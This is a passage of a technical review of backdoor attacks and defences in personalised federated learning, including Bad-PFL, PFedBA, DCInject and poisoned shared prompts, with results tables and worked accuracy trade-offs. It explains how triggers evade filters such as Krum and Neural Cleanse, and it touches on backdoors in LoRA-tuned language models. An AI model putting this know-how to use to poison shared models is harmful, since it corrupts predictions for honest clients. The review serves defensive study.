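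The poisoned prompt then raised the ASR by another 41 points, and isolation could help here. Filters did not help. With Krum, the ASR averaged 96.6% across datasets and prompt types, compared with 22.7% for the best of the older attacks. Krum rejects outliers, and in the researchers' plot of the clients' prompts, the malicious one lay almost at the centre of the honest ones.

The set-up may have favoured the attacker. Each client held five classes that no other client had, and the malicious client had images of the target class. If those images came from its own share of the data, no honest client had images of that class to correct the prompt with. The comparison with older attacks also leaves out attacks designed for shared prompts. One of these, *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), had already reached success rates above 90%.

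Small heads on a frozen network are exposed in a similar way. In *FedRACE*, Yan, Yang and Du (2025) warn that systems in which clients share such a head are open to backdoors. Du, Yan and Yang explain in their slides that this happens because all clients use the same feature space, so a link between features and a label means the same thing on every device.

Their defence keeps the head shared, and the server looks for suspicious heads. It checks how each client's head classifies typical features of every class and measures how far those classifications are from the consensus. It repeats this on random groups of clients and rejects any client that a majority of the checks flag. In the best case, the defence caught 99.3% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of honest ones.

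Typical class features may not reveal every backdoor. In the three-feature example, the attacker's head and the honest head give different answers only when the trigger feature is present. The high detection rates suggest that the poisoned heads in these experiments also differed from honest ones in other ways, differences that a more careful attacker might avoid.

Keeping the heads private would block this route without any need for detection. If the encoder is also frozen, clients exchange nothing during training, and each trains its head alone on features from the same pretrained encoder. They would still be exposed to a poisoned encoder and to triggers designed for a clean encoder.

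The size of the shared part does matter to some extent. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested backdoors in language models that clients fine-tuned through LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Planting a backdoor became noticeably harder when the adapters held only about 5% of the parameters. But the smaller adapters also did worse at their ordinary task, so part of the effect may be that they learned less of everything. The attacker was the server, which has more control over the shared parameters than any client, so the results don't directly measure what a malicious client could achieve.

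Given these results, the small size of DoBlock's shared infuser is a weak argument that it is safe. A better argument is that the infuser, unlike a shared prompt or head, does not directly determine which features go with which label. Differences between the private models should also help, but if all clients started from the same pretrained network, their models might stay similar enough for a trigger designed on one to work on the others.

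## What if the trigger uses features that honest clients learn from their own data?

Isolation keeps out links between features and labels that other clients created, but not links that a client learns by itself. A client that recognises birds has already learned from its own images to link beaks and feathers to the label "bird". If an attacker alters a photograph of a car so that the model detects faint signs of a bird, the client's private head will label the car "bird".

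In the three-feature example, a clean head failed only when attackers had trained the shared extractor to represent the trigger as evidence for class B. A trigger that resembles class B needs no such training, because any extractor that can recognise class B will respond to it. If the trigger raises the class B feature to 0.6, the image becomes (1, 0.6, 0) and the head still predicts A. If the trigger also hides some signs of class A, lowering the first feature to 0.4, the head predicts B.

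Further training on clean data is unlikely to break this link, because clean data keep reinforcing the weight from the class B feature to label B. A client that removed this weight could no longer recognise class B. In the earlier example, by contrast, the weight $\theta$ survived because clean data never moved it.

### Bad-PFL

Fan and colleagues built their attack, Bad-PFL, on this principle. The trigger differs from image to image, adding faint features of the target class and disrupting those of the true class. It changes each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range, which people can hardly see. Malicious clients also train on triggered images labelled as the target class, so that the shared parameters respond more strongly to the trigger.

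In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, Bad-PFL reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.95% under FedRep, compared with 13% to 28% for the six established attacks. Under FedBN, it reached 82.22%, compared with 28% to 59% for the established attacks. Main-task accuracy was about the same under Bad-PFL as under the established attacks.

Most of the effect comes from imitating the target class. When the researchers left out the imitation, the ASR fell to 13% or 14%, close to the 10% expected without a backdoor. When they left out only the disruption of the true class, it was still 68.56% under FedBN and 79.32% under FedRep.

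FedRep, which had resisted the older attacks best, did worse than FedBN here. Fan and colleagues suggest that FedRep clients are easier to fool because they share a feature extractor, so a pattern that looks like the target class to the attacker's model looks like it to everyone else's. FedBN clients have their own normalisation layers and may represent the same pattern differently. Results on other images fit this explanation less well:

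| Images | FedBN: ASR | FedRep: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.22% | 97.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.96% | 94.80% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.52% | 97.39% |

The two methods are nearly equal on CIFAR-100, and FedBN does slightly worse on house numbers. Private normalisation layers may therefore have helped on CIFAR-10 for some reason specific to that dataset.

A FedRep client with no images of the target class should be harder to attack, because its private head is never trained to predict that class. Fan and colleagues expect Bad-PFL to work on such clients anyway, since the global model will have learned the class from other clients. That argument applies better to methods with a shared head than to FedRep. A client protected this way would also fail to recognise genuine images of the class.

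### Is this still a backdoor?

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model, without poisoning the model first. Bad-PFL resembles both adversarial examples and backdoor attacks. Malicious clients poison the shared parameters, but the trigger exploits links between features and labels that models learn in ordinary training.

The terms "backdoor" and "natural feature" overlap. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes triggers that work on models trained normally on clean data, and calls them natural backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that nobody can tell an implanted trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the structure of the training data.

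Isolation can keep out a link that an attacker has implanted between the trigger and a label. But if the trigger would work just as often on an unpoisoned model, isolation can help only by making the clients' models less alike, so that a trigger designed using one fails on another.

A direct test would run the federated training with no malicious clients, design the trigger on one client's finished model and measure how well it works on the other clients' models. Fan and colleagues don't report one. They did use clean models as a control when showing that a dormant backdoor was present, but with triggers from two older attacks. For shared prompts, Zhai and colleagues did separate the two effects, and found that the designed trigger alone accounted for about half of the successes.

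Some indirect evidence suggests that poisoning matters little. With only one malicious client among 100, Bad-PFL still had an ASR of 94.01%, while the older attacks mostly failed. Further evidence comes from Neural Cleanse, a tool that looks for a small pattern that would push every image into one class and gives a high anomaly score to a class that is unusually easy to reach. The target class scored 2.2 under Bad-PFL, barely above the average of 1.9 for the other classes, while two older attacks produced scores of 5.7 and 5.8. The low score could mean that the attackers implanted almost nothing, or that Neural Cleanse missed an implanted backdoor because it looks for a single pattern and Bad-PFL uses a different one for each image.

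Another experiment supports the claim that the trigger contains natural features of the target class. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 after disrupting the target class's training images. It recognised only 6.7% of normal images of that class, compared with 80.3% after ordinary training. When they added the trigger's imitation of the class to the disrupted images, recognition rose to 39.1%. The imitation must therefore share some features with real examples, though far from all of them.

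Other results suggest that the number of attackers does matter. With 200 clients under FedRep, the ASR was 85.87% when ten were malicious and 98.48% when 20 were. More malicious clients poison more updates and also give the attacker more data and more chances to refine the trigger, so this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

An attacker may not need to poison anything to fool other clients. *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* reports that a malicious client can use its own model to design adversarial examples that fool them, and that common personalised methods are more vulnerable to this than centralised training. Sharing gives the attacker a model that resembles its victims' models. Local-only training would remove that advantage, but Fan and colleagues did not test attacks on it.

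Bad-PFL is also harder to use at prediction time than a fixed pattern, which someone can print on a sticker and put on an object. Bad-PFL computes a new, barely visible change for each image, so the attacker must be able to alter the image file before the victim's model receives it.

### An earlier attack that fits the trigger to the model

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, had already moved in this direction with an attack called PFedBA. Its trigger is a fixed patch, but the attacker adjusts it to suit the model, so that learning the backdoor should require nearly the same parameter changes as learning the ordinary task. An honest client's training on clean data should then tend to preserve the backdoor instead of erasing it.

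Measurements on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, support the idea that the model has to change less. In six of eight settings, malicious clients' models moved about half as far from the previous round's global model under PFedBA as under a simple attack with a fixed trigger.

Lyu and colleagues tested their attack against ten personalised methods on three image datasets and one set of network traffic, with ten malicious clients out of 100. Its ASR was never below 82.7%. Under FedRep on CIFAR-10 it was 99.4%, while five older attacks ranged from 11.3% to 73.7%. Most of those older attacks did much better than in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. Neurotoxin, for example, reached 55.9%, compared with 28.4% in Fan and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the trigger was an 8-by-8-pixel patch in the centre of a 32-by-32 image, where it can cover part of the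 object.

The results for FedBN are less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the researchers report accuracy and ASR for seven cases, including one without an attack. In five of them, both figures for FedBN match those for FedAvg with fine-tuning to a tenth of a percentage point. Two different training methods would rarely agree so closely, so the table may contain an error, or the private normalisation layers may have had no effect in those runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the researchers used LeNet, which normally has no batch normalisation layers. Without them, FedBN would have nothing to keep private.

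It is also unclear how much PFedBA depends on poisoning. When there were no attackers, models trained under FedRep gave the target label to 7.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, but Lyu and colleagues don't specify which trigger they used. If it was the finished PFedBA patch, poisoning accounts for nearly all of the 99.4%. If it was an ordinary patch, the 7.2% doesn't show whether the finished one would fool a clean model.

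### Changing the whole image

DCInject, the attack by Birhan and colleagues, changes statistics of the whole image, such as its overall brightness, instead of adding a local pattern. They argue that personalisation preserves such statistics, so the trigger should still work after a client has adapted its model. Unlike the features Bad-PFL relies on, overall brightness is present in every image and does not identify a class, so malicious clients still have to teach the model to connect the change with the target label.

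Private normalisation layers don't remove most of a change in brightness. At prediction time they use averages stored during training, so they normalise a single altered image the same way as any other.

The better of the two versions of DCInject reached an ASR of 96.83% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs. This is weak evidence for the principle, because an ordinary patch reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments, and the difference is smaller than the variation in either result.

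The main comparisons in DCInject all use FedBN, so they offer no evidence against private heads, although Birhan and colleagues conclude that the attack works across several personalised methods. The evidence here that attackers can overcome a private head comes from Bad-PFL and PFedBA.

### Filtering and cleaning

Defenders can try to limit malicious updates at the server or clean the finished model on the client. Fan and colleagues tested both approaches against Bad-PFL on CIFAR-10:

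| Defence | FedBN: accuracy | FedBN: ASR | FedRep: accuracy | FedRep: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.72% | 82.22% | 80.29% | 97.95% |
| Server: limit the size of parameters | 82.55% | 82.66% | 81.59% | 97.28% |
| Server: Multi-Krum | 66.93% | 80.28% | 70.41% | 96.15% |
| Server: median | 74.44% | 50.52% | 70.23% | 77.21% |
| Server: use only the sign of each change | 31.42% | 24.13% | 34.49% | 20.32% |
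| Client: NAD | 76.75% | 76.24% | 76.33% | 86.25% |
| Client: I-BAU | 77.78% | 75.15% | 79.58% | 76.58% |
| Client: 45 steps of fine-tuning | 82.21% | 80.12% | 81.10% | 97.01% |

Using only signs gave the lowest ASR, but the resulting model misclassified about two thirds of clean images. The median was the most effective defence that left a usable model. The server takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients, so one extreme update has little influence. The median lowered the ASR by 32 points and accuracy by 6 points under FedBN, and the ASR by 21 points and accuracy by 10 points under FedRep.

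The drop in ASR under the median also suggests that poisoning contributes to Bad-PFL's success. If the trigger exploited only what honest clients learn by themselves, limiting the malicious updates should make little difference. However, the median may also have changed the honest features that the trigger imitates. A general loss of accuracy probably does not explain the drop, because Multi-Krum lowered accuracy at least as much under FedBN and about equally under FedRep, with almost no effect on the ASR.

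However, the Multi-Krum figures may not be a fair test of that filter. According to the appendix, the server kept the five clients with the highest distance scores, whereas Multi-Krum should keep those with the lowest. This could be a mistake in the description, but if it is accurate, the server was selecting the outliers.

None of the client-side methods brought Bad-PFL's ASR below 75%. NAD retrains a model to match a copy that the client has fine-tuned on clean data. I-BAU searches for small changes that mislead the model and trains it to resist them. Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect on Bad-PFL, yet under FedBN it reduced Neurotoxin's ASR from 59.48% to 18.35%. This difference is consistent with clean data reinforcing the links that Bad-PFL uses. Simple-Tuning, which resets and retrains the private head, left an ASR of 88.82% under FedRep. The new head learns to recognise the target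 class from the same clean images as the old one.

PFedBA withstood defences better in tests by Lyu and colleagues than in tests by Fan and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues report that four server-side filters, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, left its ASR at 97.9% or more under FedRep on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST and the network traffic, its ASR stayed above 77% under FedRep after clients had cleaned their models with NAD or Neural Cleanse. Fan and colleagues, also using FedRep, report an ASR of 42.36% with Simple-Tuning and 31.88% with BAERASER, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and make the model forget it. BAERASER left Bad-PFL's ASR at 91.54%, and they point out that a fixed trigger is easier to reconstruct than one that varies between images. They give no ASR for PFedBA without a defence, so the attack may have been weaker in their setting even before any defence was applied.

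Birhan and colleagues used I-BAU against DCInject. On ResNet-10, it reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary patch to 9.52%, but it reduced the rates of the two versions of DCInject only to 66.38% and 88.76%. On VGG-16, an older and larger network, even the ordinary patch still succeeded 58.56% of the time after cleaning. It is unclear whether these were personalised models, because their attack success rates before cleaning differ from those in the FedBN experiments.

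Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PFL-ALP*, propose a newer defence in which each client purifies its own model. They argue that existing defences have limitations, such as relying on extra data. Such a method could work well against triggers unrelated to the target class, because purification can remove an implanted link without harming the client's ordinary task. It could still fail against Bad-PFL, which uses a link that the task needs.

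## What does a client gain or lose in accuracy by not averaging?

The averaged parameters that can carry a backdoor also carry what other clients have learned, so a client that keeps parameters private loses some of that knowledge. Its model may still become more accurate, because a model averaged across all clients can fit each of them poorly. Whether the client gains or loses accuracy depends on how much data it has and how much its data differ from the other clients' data.

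### The trade-off for a single number

In this invented example, $M$ clinics each want to estimate the average level of some substance in their own patients' blood. Each clinic measures $n$ patients, whose levels vary around the clinic's true average with variance $s^2$. The true averages differ between clinics, with variance $t^2$.

A clinic can rely on its own patients or use the average of all the clinics' estimates. The expected squared errors are

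$$E_{\text{local}} = \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{average}} = t^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) + \frac{s^2}{nM}$$

Averaging divides the noise by $M$, but it adds an error because the clinic's patients differ from everyone else's. The factor $1 - 1/M$ appears because the clinic is part of the average. Comparing the two formulas shows that averaging is better whenever $t^2$ is less than $s^2/n$, however many clinics there are. The number of clinics only affects how much a clinic gains or loses.

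Now suppose $a$ of the clinics are malicious and add $b$ to the values they report. This moves the average by $ab/M$ and adds $(ab/M)^2$ to its error, while the local estimate stays the same. A clinic could also compromise by taking the midpoint between its own estimate and the average. With $s^2 = 1$ and 20 clinics of 20 patients each, the errors are:

| Estimate | Similar clinics ($t^2 = 0.01$) | Similar clinics, eight add 1 | Dissimilar clinics ($t^2 = 0.1$) |
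|---|---|---|---|
| Own patients only | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Half own, half average | 0.017 | 0.057 | 0.038 |
| Average only | 0.012 | 0.172 | 0.098 |

When the clinics are similar and honest, averaging removes about three quarters of the error they would have working alone. With three attackers, averaging would still be more accurate than working alone, with an error of 0.035, but a fourth would raise the error to 0.052 and make it less accurate. With eight, the average has more than three times the error of working alone. When the clinics are dissimilar, working alone is more accurate than averaging even without attackers, but the compromise is more accurate than either.

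The best weight to give the average isn't always 50%. Against eight attackers, a clinic that gave it a weight of 22% would have an error of 0.040, slightly lower than if it worked alone. But the clinic could choose that weight only if it knew roughly how strong the attack was.

The malicious clinics make the estimate worse for ordinary patients, whereas a backdoor hardly affects ordinary inputs. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, FedAvg's prediction error was 16.59 cycles without an attack and 16.86 with the backdoor that hid engine faults. A client that chose how much to share by checking its accuracy would therefore share about as much as if everyone were honest, so it has to weigh the risk of a backdoor separately.

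### How much to share when some clients are malicious

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of compromise in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, for clients who know that some of the others may be malicious, but not which ones. Their term for the weight on the average is the "collaboration level", written $c$ here. A client works alone at $c = 0$ and relies entirely on the average at $c = 1$.

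In their analysis, the server replaces the plain average with a robust rule, such as one that drops extreme values. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' true average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest clients' values, so a smaller $\kappa$ means a better rule. In the example with similar clinics, that variance is about 0.06, with 0.05 from noise and 0.01 from real differences. A rule with $\kappa = 0.5$ would add a squared error of at most about 0.03, however large a shift the attackers chose.

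For a client that differs from the others by a typical amount, their formula for the best collaboration level simplifies to

$$c^* = \frac{1}{1+\kappa} \cdot \frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n + t^2}$$

The second fraction is the best level when everyone is honest, 0.83 for the similar clinics and 0.33 for the dissimilar ones. With $\kappa = 0.5$, these levels fall to 0.56 and 0.22. The formula minimises an upper limit on the error, so the true optimum may differ somewhat.

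Allouah and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 600 clients, each holding 20 observations. The best levels followed the predicted trends. Even when a quarter of the clients were attackers, a well-chosen level halved the error compared with working alone. When a sixth were attackers, the best level stayed below 1 however noisy the clients' own data were.

The researchers extend the analysis to classification with two labels. They conclude that training alone is often better when the task is simple and clients differ noticeably. Their proofs assume that most clients are honest and that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of deep networks.

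The formula also applies the same level of collaboration to every layer. Methods such as FedRep instead set $c$ to 1 for the shared layers and 0 for the private ones. That makes sense if some layers need far more training data than others, or if the best weights differ between clients mainly in a few layers.

### Why sharing the extractor saves data

In FedRep, each client keeps its head private, which needs little data to train, and shares the feature extractor, which needs a lot. Collins and colleagues proved how much this can reduce the data needed in a simplified, linear version. In that version, each input consists of $d$ numbers, the shared extractor reduces them to $k$ features, and each client's head has $k$ weights.

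A client that trains alone needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. If $M$ clients train the extractor together, each needs only about

$$\frac{d}{M} + \log M$$

examples, ignoring constant factors. For inputs of 1,000 numbers and 100 clients, that is about 15 examples instead of 1,000.

The full expression, however, multiplies $d/M$ by $k^2$ and $\log M$ by $k^3$. With only five features ($k = 5$), the 15 examples become about 830 even without the other factors, which removes most of the saving. This is an upper limit, so clients may need fewer examples in practice. The proof also assumes honest clients, labels without noise, and a single set of features that fits every client exactly.

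For more realistic networks, Pillutla and colleagues proved that training a model with shared and private parameters converges even when only some clients take part in each round. The proof does not establish how accurate a client's model will be on new data. In their experiments with images, text and speech, keeping a small fraction of the parameters private gave most of the accuracy benefit of a complete personal model.

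### Accuracy when clients hold different classes

Collins and colleagues also compared FedRep with local-only training on real data. They split two photograph collections so that each client had only a few classes, and also used handwritten letters (FEMNIST) and tweets labelled as positive or negative (Sent140). These are the average accuracies on the clients' own test data:

| Data | Examples per client | Classes per client | Local-only | FedAvg | Ditto | FedRep |
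|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2 | 89.79% | 42.65% | 85.39% | 87.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5 | 70.68% | 51.78% | 70.34% | 75.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2 | 78.30% | 44.31% | 80.36% | 83.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 5 | 75.29% | 23.94% | 78.91% | 79.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 20 | 41.29% | 31.97% | 56.34% | 56.10% |
| FEMNIST | About 148 | 3 | 60.86% | 51.64% | 68.28% | 78.56% |
| Sent140 | About 72 | 2 | 69.88% | 52.75% | 71.04% | 72.41% |

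Local-only training was more accurate than FedRep only where clients had 250 examples of each of two classes. With fewer examples or more classes, FedRep did better, by 15 percentage points on CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per client. This fits the clinic example, since a client with plenty of data and an easy task has little to gain from other clients.

A client that chose FedRep for its resistance to backdoors would also have lost almost no accuracy here by keeping its head private instead of using Ditto, in which the whole personal model follows a shared one. Ditto was more accurate in only one row, by 0.24 points.

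FedAvg did worse than local-only training in every row, but the table probably makes it look worse than it is. The runs on photographs lasted only 100 rounds, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each. When Qin and colleagues ran FedAvg on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 rounds, with less extreme differences between clients, it reached 74% to 78% accuracy. Even then, retraining a private head with their Simple-Tuning defence raised accuracy from about 78% to 81% on ResNet-18 and from 74% to 76% on the smaller network. But the same procedure lowered the accuracy of Ditto models on the smaller network by about a point.

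Under domain skew the order can reverse, as in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, where FedAvg clearly beat local-only training. Results on clients with few classes are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a client loses under domain skew by training alone.

### Loosening Ditto's tie to the global model

A Ditto client can make its model more independent by lowering the penalty $\lambda$, but Qin and colleagues found that this slowed training and hardly reduced the attack's success.

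The personal model learns from other clients only through the penalty, so a weaker penalty slows its learning of both useful knowledge and the malicious association. In the earlier calculation, 100 steps closed about 63% of the gap between a personal parameter and its global value. With a tenth of the penalty, the same 100 steps would close less than 10%.

### How much of the gap can sharing close?

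The aircraft-engine study compares each method with two reference points. A model that the researchers trained on all four clients' data together had a root-mean-square error of 13.77 cycles when predicting engine life. Models that the clients trained alone averaged 17.92. The share of the gap that a method closes is

$$\frac{17.92 - \text{the method's error}}{17.92 - 13.77}$$

With honest clients, FedRep had an error of 15.02 cycles over three runs, which closed 69.9% of the gap. FedAvg had an error of 17.95 cycles and closed none of it. Adding a penalty that keeps each client's copy close to the global model closed 21%, and changing how much each client counts in the average closed 10%.

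The 69.9% probably overstates how well FedRep performed. The researchers tested the local-only models on engines from both groups of clients, but tested each FedRep client only on engines like its own. They later describe testing only on similar engines as systematically more favourable.

The study also gives approximate local-only errors for each type of engine, which allow a rough correction. They are about 15.0 for engines with one kind of fault and 18.0 for engines with two. If these figures come from clients tested on their own type of engine, FedRep closed a little over half of the gap. Nearly all of the improvement went to clients whose engines had two kinds of fault, where the error fell to 15.39. The other clients' error fell only to 14.65, so they could have trained alone with almost no loss of accuracy.

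The result for FedAvg is too pessimistic because it comes from a single run. FedAvg's error averaged 16.59 over the five runs used as a baseline for the attacks, which would close about a third of the gap. FedRep still did better, but by about half as much as in the main comparison, and on a more favourable test.

On harder data, where each engine runs under six flight conditions, FedRep's error was 19.59 and FedAvg's was 20.33, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers say this is because private heads help with differences between clients, while most of the difficulty here is within each client's own data.

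Filtering reduced accuracy more than private heads did in the same study. Without any attack, using Krum instead of averaging raised the error from 16.59 to 18.65 cycles, which is higher than the average error for local-only training on the same test engines. An operator who adds such a filter could lose all the accuracy that clients gain by training together.

### Network size and the amount of data per client

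*FL-PLAS*, which also keeps the classifier private, shows how the cost varies between networks. These are the accuracies with 90% of clients malicious, next to a model without an attack:

| Data and network | No attack | FedAvg under attack | *FL-PLAS* under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 79% | 65% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 48% | 34% | 47% |

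On MNIST, the private classifier lowered accuracy by three points and doubled the number of errors. The researchers attribute this to LeNet's small size, since clients share only two of its four layers and so learn less from one another. In five larger networks they list, the classifier holds less than 0.4% of the parameters.

Larger networks still lose some accuracy. MobileNet also lost three points compared with the model without an attack, although the number of errors rose by only about a seventh. With so many malicious clients, part of that loss could come from a poorer shared extractor rather than the private classifier. Under the same attack, *FL-PLAS* was more accurate than FedAvg by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. In the earlier layer test, keeping one more layer of MobileNet private lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

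The amount of data per client probably matters more when the private part of the model is large. DoBlock keeps the entire classifying model private, and Tan and colleagues found that its accuracy fell when they divided the same data among more clients. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of examples per client.

The clinic example shows the same effect. Splitting the 400 patients among 40 clinics instead of 20 leaves each clinic with ten patients instead of 20. If the clinics are similar and none is an attacker, the error of the average stays at about 0.012, but the local error doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

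In Collins and colleagues' experiments on real images, local-only accuracy fell by 11.5 points, from 89.79% to 78.30%, when they reduced the number of examples per client from 500 to 50 and increased the number of clients tenfold. FedRep lost 4.4 points, and FedAvg gained 1.7. DoBlock's loss might fall between those of local-only training and FedRep, since its clients share less than FedRep's do. Tan and colleagues don't compare DoBlock's decline with that of other methods, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy clients lose by keeping a model private.

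### Who bears the cost?

The average error across clients can hide large differences between them. Suppose one of the 20 similar clinics has only five patients and another has 200, while the rest still have 20. Working alone, the small clinic has an error of 0.2 and the large one 0.005. The plain average of the clinics' models would give either of them an error of about 0.012. The large clinic is therefore more accurate alone, while the small one would lose most of its accuracy by not averaging.

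Pillutla and colleagues found in experiments that personalisation made some devices less accurate, even though average accuracy rose. This happened whether they personalised the whole model or only part of it. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, did not solve the problem. An operator should therefore check the results for individual clients before making private layers compulsory.

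Better shared features can help a client with few examples, but they cannot help its private head learn a class that is missing from the client's data. If a hospital has no cases of a rare disease, for example, its head would never predict that disease.

How well a new client does depends on which part of the model is private. In FedRep, a new client trains only a head, so the number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of features, $k$, instead of the number of input values, $d$. In a simulation by Collins and colleagues with 20 input values and two features, a new client could fit an accurate model with as few as two examples. A client training alone would have needed about 20.

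A new client in DoBlock would receive the infuser, which changes the style of an image, but no classifier, so it would have to train one on its own data. It could save time by copying another client's model, but it would then have to trust that client, because a copied model can carry a complete backdoor. It would also have to trust the source of any pretrained model it used.

Isolation is also a problem for operators who need one model to distribute, for example in an app for people who took no part in the training. FedAvg produces such a model, but FedRep produces a shared extractor and many heads. The operator could average the heads at the end, but that would combine the malicious heads with the honest ones. It could instead train a new head on its own clean data, if it has any. Ditto provides a complete global model, but that model offers no more protection than FedAvg.

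### Accuracy on whose data?

Most of these comparisons test each client's model on data like the client's own. This is reasonable for a phone keyboard that serves one person, but less reassuring for a hospital whose patients may change. It can also understate how much accuracy a client loses by not averaging.

In the CIFAR-10 test with two classes per client, local-only models reached 89.79%, but they only had to choose between two classes. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten classes, such a model would get every image of the other eight wrong, so its accuracy would fall to about 18%, a fifth of 89.79%. A FedRep model would do no better, because its head has also seen only two classes. FedAvg had the lowest accuracy on the clients' own data, but it would be by far the most accurate on the balanced test set. It would stay near 43%, since it learns all ten classes and its clients' test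 data together cover them.

The same issue arises in the engine data, where two clients have no fan faults. Their private heads could work well for years and then fail to recognise the first fan fault. The aircraft-engine study gives FedRep's error only for engines like each client's own, so it doesn't show whether sharing the extractor would help a client recognise a fault that is new to it.

*FL-PLAS* seems to be an exception. Its definition of accuracy implies that the researchers tested every honest client's model on the full test set. An accuracy of 76% on CIFAR-10 would then be surprisingly high for private classifiers, because the clients had very uneven mixes of classes and many would have had few or no images of some classes. This may be because the classifiers could recognise all the classes from the start, since the researchers mention pretrained models when they discuss the results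 for Krum. If so, clients that start from random parameters could lose much more accuracy than these results suggest.

A client could keep a copy of the global model for unfamiliar inputs and use its private model for everything else. But an image containing the trigger might look unfamiliar, and the client would then pass it to the global model, which is more likely to contain the backdoor.
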